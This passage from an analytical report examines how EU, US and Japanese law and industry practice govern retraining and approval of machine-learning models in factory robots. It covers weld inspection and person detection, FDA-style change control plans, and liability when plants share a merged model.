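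The regulation requires a log of versions but doesn't explicitly require copies of the weights. Without those copies, nobody could test an old version after an accident. A person detector that retrained every night would produce about 1,800 versions in five years. Logging their names and hashes would take almost no space. Storing the weights too, at 100 megabytes per version, would take about 180 gigabytes if the whole fleet shared one model.

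It's less clear what the one-year decision record has to contain. If a detector processes 20 images a second around the clock, storing one four-byte score per image takes about 2.5 gigabytes a year. Storing every image at the resolution of Bosch's needle station would take more than 800 terabytes before compression. A manufacturer might keep the scores for the full year but only the images taken around each stop. It would then lose the images of people the detector missed, unless someone noticed and saved them in time.

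The version log and the decision record serve only to show compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation doesn't create a public record of model changes.

EN 50742, a standard for these requirements, is in preparation. According to the European Commission's minutes, the European standards bodies aimed to publish it in October 2026 and have it officially referenced before the regulation applies.

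### When an update turns a user into a manufacturer

A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. Under Article 3(16), a modification is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer had not foreseen or planned the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
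4. Dealing with that risk requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Suppose a plant retrains a robot's guidance model, and its arm now swings through a space where people walk. To make this safe, the plant has to install a laser scanner and reprogram the safety controller to respond to it. If the robot's manufacturer didn't foresee such a change, the modification is substantial. The plant must then carry out the conformity assessment, declare on its own responsibility that the robot complies, and keep the technical documents for ten years. The modification would also bring a robot bought before 2027 under the new rules. If the existing protective devices already cover the new path, the same update isn't a substantial modification.

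The fourth condition fits guards and wiring better than neural networks. An update that makes a person detector miss more people clearly increases a risk, but the remedy is to restore the old weights. Because that requires no new guard, the update might not count as a substantial modification, even though it is more dangerous than many changes that do. EU law on work equipment still requires employers to keep machines safe throughout their working life, whoever caused the problem.

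Manufacturers can keep retraining outside the definition by planning for it, but they must then cover it in their risk assessment, which has to include the hazards of the machine's intended evolution. It is unclear how specific the plan has to be. It is much more reasonable to call a particular update foreseen if the manual specifies which layers users may change, what images they need and which tests the retrained model must pass than if it merely permits users to retrain the model.

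Shared training makes it harder to decide who modified a machine, because when several companies average their models' weights, none of them trained the resulting model alone. Article 18 places the duties on whoever carries out the modification, which probably means the company that loads the merged model onto its robot. A company that lets its robots load other companies' updates automatically would then be responsible for changes it had never examined.

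### The move out of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some that serve as safety components in products. Manufacturers of machines with such components expected to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, so the Act's detailed requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight no longer apply directly to machinery.

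The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a binding measure it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's rules start to apply to high-risk AI in other products.

Lawmakers justified the move as a simplification that would avoid overlaps and give machine makers rules suited to their sector. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. But the same 2026 regulation notes that the AI Act complements product laws without duplicating them, and lets companies combine their risk and quality procedures, so overlap was a weaker reason for the move than it first appears.

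KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Disagreement over the list of product laws also delayed the overall deal, which had been expected in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

One objection is that nobody yet knows what will replace the AI Act's requirements. The Commission must ensure a consistent level of protection, but EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the delegated act contains. Machines won't be unregulated between January 2027 and August 2028, because the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning will apply.

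Trade unions have a more specific reason to object. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. This duty doesn't apply directly to machinery after the change in the law, and it isn't among the provisions that the delegated act must reflect. A 1989 directive still requires employers to consult workers about the safety effects of new technology, but it doesn't specifically require them to tell workers that a robot uses high-risk AI.

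The dispute over self-evolving behaviour also affects whether the AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI safety component is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. If a built-in person detector with fixed weights isn't self-evolving, it may not need such an assessment, and the new requirements may not apply to it.

### Planned changes and continued learning under the AI Act

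The AI Act deals more explicitly with retraining than the Machinery Regulation does. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

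For example, a provider could document that a detector will retrain each month on new images, that only its last layers will change, and that it will keep its old weights if the new ones fail a fixed test. A monthly update within those limits wouldn't need a new assessment. An update that changed the whole network, or used the detector for a new purpose, could need one.

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A model that labels its own training images creates this kind of feedback loop.

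The delegated act for machinery must reflect Article 15, so a rule on feedback loops should carry over. It doesn't have to reflect Article 43, which contains the exception for planned changes. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes the manufacturer foresaw, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to set out the limits of those changes in as much detail as Article 43 does. The delegated act could narrow this difference, because it must reflect Article 17, which requires a quality management system with procedures for handling modifications.

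### Weld inspection, arm guidance and person detection

The same update process can lead to very different legal duties, depending on what the model does:

| Model | Performs a safety function? | Outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation | Main effect when the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Probably not | No | Few machinery duties; vehicle law still applies to the seats |
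| Arm guidance | Usually not | No | New weights must not lead to hazardous movement, and the change may be a substantial modification |
| Person detection, fixed weights | Yes | Disputed if built in; currently needed if sold separately | The version log must cover the new weights |
| Person detection, keeps learning | Yes | Yes | Learned changes must not create hazards, and the machine must record its safety decisions |

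The table's classification of weld inspection is less certain than it looks. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added a rule to the AI Act that AI used only for "non-safety related aspects" of quality control isn't a safety component, but finding cracks in car seats is arguably safety-related. Under another rule, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, and a missed crack could injure a passenger. The inspection model still probably isn't high-risk, because the machinery rules don't require a third-party assessment of a robot that only sorts welds.

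The seats are still regulated, because EU vehicle law requires carmakers to keep production in line with the approved design and to recall vehicles that present a serious risk. Those rules apply to the finished product, so the car-seat maker may change its inspection model as often as it likes, provided the seats remain sound.

If one network performs two tasks, the stricter category should apply to any part that both tasks use. For example, if a network uses the same layers to find cracks and detect people, an update to those layers meant only for finding cracks also changes safety software. The robot's version log then has to include the update, and a change that could weaken person detection is not allowed.

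### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers products with digital elements, which include most modern robots. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, though manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026.

Manufacturers must provide security updates without delay and usually free of charge during a support period, which normally lasts at least five years. They must also distribute updates securely and protect programs, data and settings against unauthorised changes. Where technically feasible, they must supply security updates separately from updates that change what the product does. A plant could then fix a security flaw in a robot without having to accept a new vision model.

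The act favours automatic installation of security updates for many products, but a recital excludes industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations. The act therefore gives factories no reason to load new models automatically.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines a substantial modification as a change that affects compliance with its cybersecurity requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. New weights that help a model recognise another kind of crack would usually do neither. An update that opened a new connection between robots might affect cybersecurity compliance, even if the vision model became no more dangerous.

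The Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity provisions start almost eleven months before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act. Many industry papers called for a delay to align the two laws. In April 2026, the European Commission replied that it foresaw no delay, according to its minutes.

### The United States and Japan

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and on cutting the power before maintenance, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The US counterpart of ISO 10218, R15.06, is voluntary. An employer therefore doesn't need a notified body's approval to load a new person detector, though OSHA can penalise the employer if the robot exposes workers to a recognised hazard.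 The federal scheme for authorising planned changes to AI in advance covers medical devices, not factory robots.

US vehicle-safety law covers faulty seat welds and requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects. As in Europe, the law applies to the seats and doesn't require anyone to approve the inspection model.

Japan also places much of the responsibility on employers. Its Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires a fence or other protection where contact with a moving robot could endanger workers. Under a 2013 labour ministry notice, people may work beside a robot without a fence if a risk assessment shows no such danger, or if the robot meets the relevant ISO standards. An update to the vision model that changes the arm's speed or path could invalidate the assessment that justified removing the fence.

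Under Japanese law, employers should also try to reassess the risks when they change equipment or working methods. New weights could count as such a change if they alter how the robot moves or detects people. The robot rules focus on contact with the machine and don't distinguish between a model with fixed weights and one that retrains every night.

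## Who should approve an update

For a model that only sorts welds, the law largely leaves it to the company to decide who approves new weights. The car-seat maker can choose among four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Basis for the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central review | People responsible for the whole fleet | Results from every plant, sometimes without the images | Delay |
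| Plant approval | An engineer at one plant | That plant's own welds and photographs | Overlooks harm at other plants |
| Test gate | Software, using a rule that people set earlier | A set of labelled images | Overlooks defects that the test set lacks |
| No check | Nobody | None | Faults come to light only in production |

A test gate still depends on human judgement, but people apply that judgement before any particular update exists, when they choose the test images and the pass mark. EcoFlow has such a gate for its solar-panel models. SOP and Collective Experience Learning, the two robot fleets that learn through the cloud, come closest to releasing updates with no check.

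A company can also use different arrangements for different decisions. Letting one robot load an update is a much smaller decision than sending it to the other eleven.

### What suppliers describe

Srivatsav Nambi, the founding AI scientist at the inspection company Elementary, thinks no quality engineer should accept a model that keeps modifying itself in production without anyone's approval, because it would be impossible to trace or validate. He rejects such models in Control Design's *How to solve the SKU changeover bottleneck with a self-learning vision system*, although "self-learning," a term some suppliers use to sell inspection, sounds like it describes one.

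In the design Nambi describes, each station starts from a general model that the supplier trains centrally. When a new product arrives, the station observes parts for a few minutes without giving verdicts and adds the representative ones to its baseline, its record of what a normal part looks like. The baseline then stays fixed until someone applies an explicit update, based on reviewed feedback from operators or on a new version from a central platform. If an operator overrides a verdict, the system logs the correction for a later update without changing the current model.

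This is much stricter than unreviewed sharing, but Nambi also wants stations to adapt to each product without human intervention, so a new baseline can apparently go live at every changeover without anyone approving it. If a welding machine is set wrong during those few minutes and makes every weld too shallow, shallow welds become the baseline. A plant could reduce this risk by cutting open a few of the first welds. Elementary sells inspection systems, and the article sets out design principles without showing how closely the company's customers follow them.

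ABB, a large robot maker, has invested in LandingAI, whose software lets people train vision models without programming. In its announcement, ABB promises that end users and system integrators, the companies that install robots, "can retrain the AI for new scenarios on their own". ABB is piloting uses that include quality inspection. Neither the announcement nor *Advanced eyes for any robot*, ABB's product page for its EyeMotion vision software, mentions an approval step. ABB offers EyeMotion for inspection in car factories.

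In October 2026 ABB added a tool called AI Robot Trainer to EyeMotion. Marc Segura, who heads ABB Robotics, describes data collection, training, deployment and optimisation as one continuous loop in American Machinist's *Training, Deploying, Optimizing AI-Powered Robotics* (2026). The rollout begins with a robot module that handles clothing, according to Automation World's *Work It! Automation For The Fashion Runway* (2026). A bad grasp there is much less serious than a missed crack in a car seat. Automation World's *Universal Robots and Scale AI Launch Robot AI Trainer* reports that Universal Robots also advertises continuous feedback from robots in production, to improve models that control movement.

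A continuous loop can still include a person who approves each deployment, and marketing pages are unlikely to describe approval procedures. Three suppliers are also too few to show what the industry does. But a buyer can't assume that the supplier has decided who approves updates, and should ask whether the tool can block a new model until a named person approves it.

### The case for central review

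Central review is worthwhile if local tests miss some harms, reviewers who can see the whole fleet can find them, and delaying the update does less damage than the errors that review prevents.

Local tests miss some harms. For example, tests at plant 1 can't show that an update has made the model worse at finding the pores that occur only at plant 3. An engineer under pressure to meet a production target may also be too quick to accept an update that rejects fewer parts.

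Central reviewers need data from the plants to find the harm, and counts of missed defects for each type would often be enough. If plant 3 reports that the update catches only 6 of its 12 daily pores, the reviewers can see the problem without photographs.

However, software could collect the same counts and block the update automatically, so much of the case for central review is a case for testing across the whole fleet. People can add judgement about things the rule doesn't cover. They might notice that the training photographs date from a week when a lamp was failing, or that the test set contains no examples of the new crack. But they can also miss such gaps, as CrowdStrike did.

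Reviewers can check a plant's labels even if most or all of its images stay there. They need to check them because if someone at the plant labelled harmless scratches as cracks, the counts could look excellent and still be wrong. The plant could send just a week's 42 photographs of the crack, which at the resolution of Bosch's needle station would take up about 55 megabytes uncompressed, roughly half as much as a 100-megabyte model. If those photographs are confidential, the reviewers could view them on the plant's computers, or a second inspector at the plant could label a sample without seeing the first inspector's labels.

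### When updates arrive every day

Frequent updates can turn review into a formality. Suppose all twelve robots retrain every night and send their models to a central team. If each model takes an hour to review, the team has 12 hours of work a day. If one update in 50 is bad, a reviewer who approves everything without checking will be right 98% of the time, and a bad update will arrive only about every four days. The reviewer's record would look good until one of those updates caused obvious harm.

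It is unclear how often factory reviewers catch bad updates, and Elementary and ABB give no figures. The closest evidence concerns people who judge images, such as the CERN sensor inspectors, who tend to approve every alarm when they are shown only alarms. Reviewers who see only updates that have already passed an automatic test could plausibly fall into a similar habit of agreeing with the software. But judging a photograph is a different task from judging a model, and we can't tell from the CERN example how large the effect would be.

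A company can test its reviewers by giving them some updates that engineers have deliberately made worse, on a system that can't release them to the robots. If the reviewers catch 29 out of 29, the company can be 95% confident that they detect at least 90% of such updates. At one planted update a week, the test takes more than six months.

Giving reviewers less to check would probably help sooner. With federated learning, the team has one merged model to approve instead of twelve. Reviewers can also focus on the welds where the old and new models disagree. In the earlier five-day comparison, these included 45 defective welds. At 10 seconds per photograph, a reviewer could look at all 45 in under eight minutes and would see the 13 defects that only the old model caught.

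### What waiting costs

While a central team reviews the update for the new crack, the old model keeps passing six cracked welds a day at the affected robot, or 126 over a three-week review. If the review blocks an update that misses 5% of familiar defects instead of 2%, it prevents 3.6 extra misses a day across the fleet. That update would have needed to run unnoticed for 35 days to let through as many defective welds as the delay did.

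The review also has to be worth its cost when most updates are sound. It prevents more missed defects than it causes if:

*q* × *m* × *T* > *c* × *D*

*q* is the probability that the update is bad and the review stops it, *m* is the number of extra defects such an update would miss each day, and *T* is the number of days it would run before anyone noticed. On the other side, *c* is the number of defects that get through each day of waiting, and *D* is the length of the review in days.

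If *q* is 10%, *m* is 3.6 and *T* is 30 days, the review prevents an average of 10.8 missed defects. If six cracked welds get through each day during the review, it has to finish in less than 1.8 days to prevent more missed defects than it causes. But if an update only reduces false rejects, *c* is zero and a slow review causes no missed defects, although the factory keeps rejecting good welds until the review ends.

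For the crack, judging by these figures, immediately loading the update on every robot seems better than keeping the old model everywhere. Even the bad version would reduce the fleet's missed defects from 8.4 a day to 6, if it caught every crack. But the plants could also have a person inspect the affected robot's welds during the review, or load the update on that robot alone.

The table shows how many missed defects each option would add over three weeks to the roughly 50 that the fleet would miss anyway. The assumptions are that the update catches every crack and that an inspector finds 80% of them.

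| During the three-week review | Extra misses if the update is sound | Extra misses if it misses 5% of familiar defects |
|---|---|---|
| Old model on all robots | 126 | 126 |
| Old model, with a person checking the affected robot's welds | 25 | 25 |
| Update on all twelve robots | 0 | 76 |
| Update on the affected robot only | 0 | 6 |

Loading the update only where the crack occurs gives the full benefit at about a twelfth of the risk. Human inspection is better if the update isn't ready or has failed its test, provided the crack is visible on the surface.

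The local release is no longer enough once the crack appears at other robots. If a bad batch of steel caused six cracked welds a day at every robot, the eleven still using the old model would pass a total of 66 a day without any warning. Running the update in shadow mode on those eleven could provide a warning, and would also give the reviewers results from every robot's own camera.

An inspection fleet should probably divide the decision. A plant engineer, who has the photographs and can cut open a weld, approves the update for the affected robot after it passes a test gate. The central team decides whether the other robots get it. Until then, the affected robot has to stay out of any averaging, or part of the update will reach the others anyway.

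This division doesn't suit a model that detects people. A mistake by a single robot can injure someone, so even a trial on one robot isn't low-risk. The robot should keep its old model or stop until people who understand the safety function have approved the new one.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Makers of medical software also want to improve their models often, but in the United States a significant change to a device normally needs a new authorisation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. In draft guidance, the FDA has proposed a policy on such plans for medical devices in general.

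FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts for AI devices, and the FDA's 2025 version keeps them. A factory could write a similar plan for its inspection model:

| Part of the plan | What the FDA recommends | Possible content for the welding fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes and how often to expect them | Retrain the last layers on new photographs of weld defects, at most once a week |
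| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with pass marks fixed in advance | Catch 29 out of 29 new cracks, and miss at most three more of 600 familiar defects than the current or original model |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | Missed cracks could injure passengers, and small losses could add up over many updates |

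The description also has to state whether software or people will make each change, and whether every device will get the same change. If changes will differ between sites, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify this. A description of updates to a factory fleet needs the same information, since an update for one robot's lighting may be wrong for the rest.

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest version. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't make the change. A repeat test is acceptable if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable, but a company in a hurry could abuse it to keep retesting a bad update.

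Under such a plan, the car-seat maker could approve the type of change before the crack appeared. Once the update was trained, collecting 29 more cracked welds to test it would take 5 days. If nobody inspected the welds by hand, 30 cracked ones would get through in that time, compared with 126 during a three-week review.

Updates approved in advance still need checking, because US quality rules also require the manufacturer to review and approve changes to a device's design. The FDA will consider plans that let software make changes automatically, but it notes that these are more complex and suggests limiting what the software may change. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having its devices seized, and changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

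These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 had a plan. More than half of those 28 were in radiology, where the software interprets images, as an inspection model does.

An update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans, shows how a plan works. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared version 2 with the authorised version 1 on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 patients, the software uses version 1.

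Version 2 detected the disease in 44.6% of the patients who had it, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, compared with 86.6%. The two versions disagreed on 10 patients. The published rates imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 was right about the other two, which were regressions. The plan had specified in advance that neither rate could fall by more than 10 percentage points. Version 2 met that requirement with statistical confidence, although the sample was too small to show that it was better.

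A 10-point margin would be far too loose for seat welds, because it would allow the miss rate to rise from 2% to 12%. The car-seat maker can copy the procedure, but it has to choose its own margin and collect enough defects to test it. Fibresolve also made one planned change, which is much easier to review than a new model every night.

Factories can specify the changes, tests and pass marks before anyone has an update they want to release. But no outside body with the FDA's authority would authorise the car-seat maker's plan or penalise the company for ignoring it, unless a customer such as a carmaker wrote the plan into its contract. A new kind of crack is also hard to describe before anyone has seen it. The plan could cover "new surface cracks visible to the existing cameras", but this is less specific than adding lung capacity to a diagnosis, so the approval relies more heavily on the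 test.

The FDA's approach also assumes that one manufacturer controls the changes. With peer-to-peer averaging, every exchange creates another model, so a plan that requires testing each version before use would stop the exchanges or greatly slow them.

### Who answers for a merged model

A shared model can have many contributors. A robot maker may supply the original weights, an integrator may set the threshold and adjust the cameras, and several plants may train the model further. ABB, for example, promises that both integrators and end users can retrain models. If the merged model misses a defect, each contributor may be able to show that its own work passed its tests.

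Suppose the shared model gives a certain pore a defect score of 0.60, and the threshold is 0.50. This kind of pore occurs only at plant 3. Plants 1 and 2 retrain on their own welds, which lowers the score by 0.18 and 0.15, while plant 3's training leaves it unchanged. For simplicity, assume that averaging the weights also averages these changes. The score then falls by 0.11 to 0.49, and the merged model passes the pore.

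The score would have been 0.525 without plant 1 and 0.51 without plant 2. In either case the model would have caught the pore, so each plant could blame the other. Neither plant was careless, and neither had an image of the pore that could have revealed the problem. Whoever released the merged model was best placed to find it, because they could have asked plant 3 to test the model first.

This is a good reason to make whoever releases the merged model responsible for testing it at every plant that will use it. The other contributors should answer for what they control:

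| Contributor | What it should answer for |
|---|---|
| Robot maker | The original model and the software that installs updates |
| Integrator | Camera set-up, the threshold and the connection to the robot |
| Plant that trains | Correct labels and working cameras |
| Operator of the merging server | Tests of the merged model and the decision to offer it |
| Plant that loads the model | The final decision to use it, and checks on its own robots |

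These are suggestions for a contract, and the law may assign responsibility differently. Under the EU's machinery rules, the company that loads a merged model probably has the duties that follow from a substantial modification, whatever it has agreed with the other companies. A contract could still give that company the right to see the test results and to recover its costs from a partner that supplied bad labels.

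In a fleet without a server, nobody fills the role in the fourth row of the table. Each plant has to test models against only the defects it has seen itself, even though other companies may have partly trained those models. If the plants belong to different companies, they should agree before they first exchange models on who can stop the sharing and who pays for rechecking the welds.
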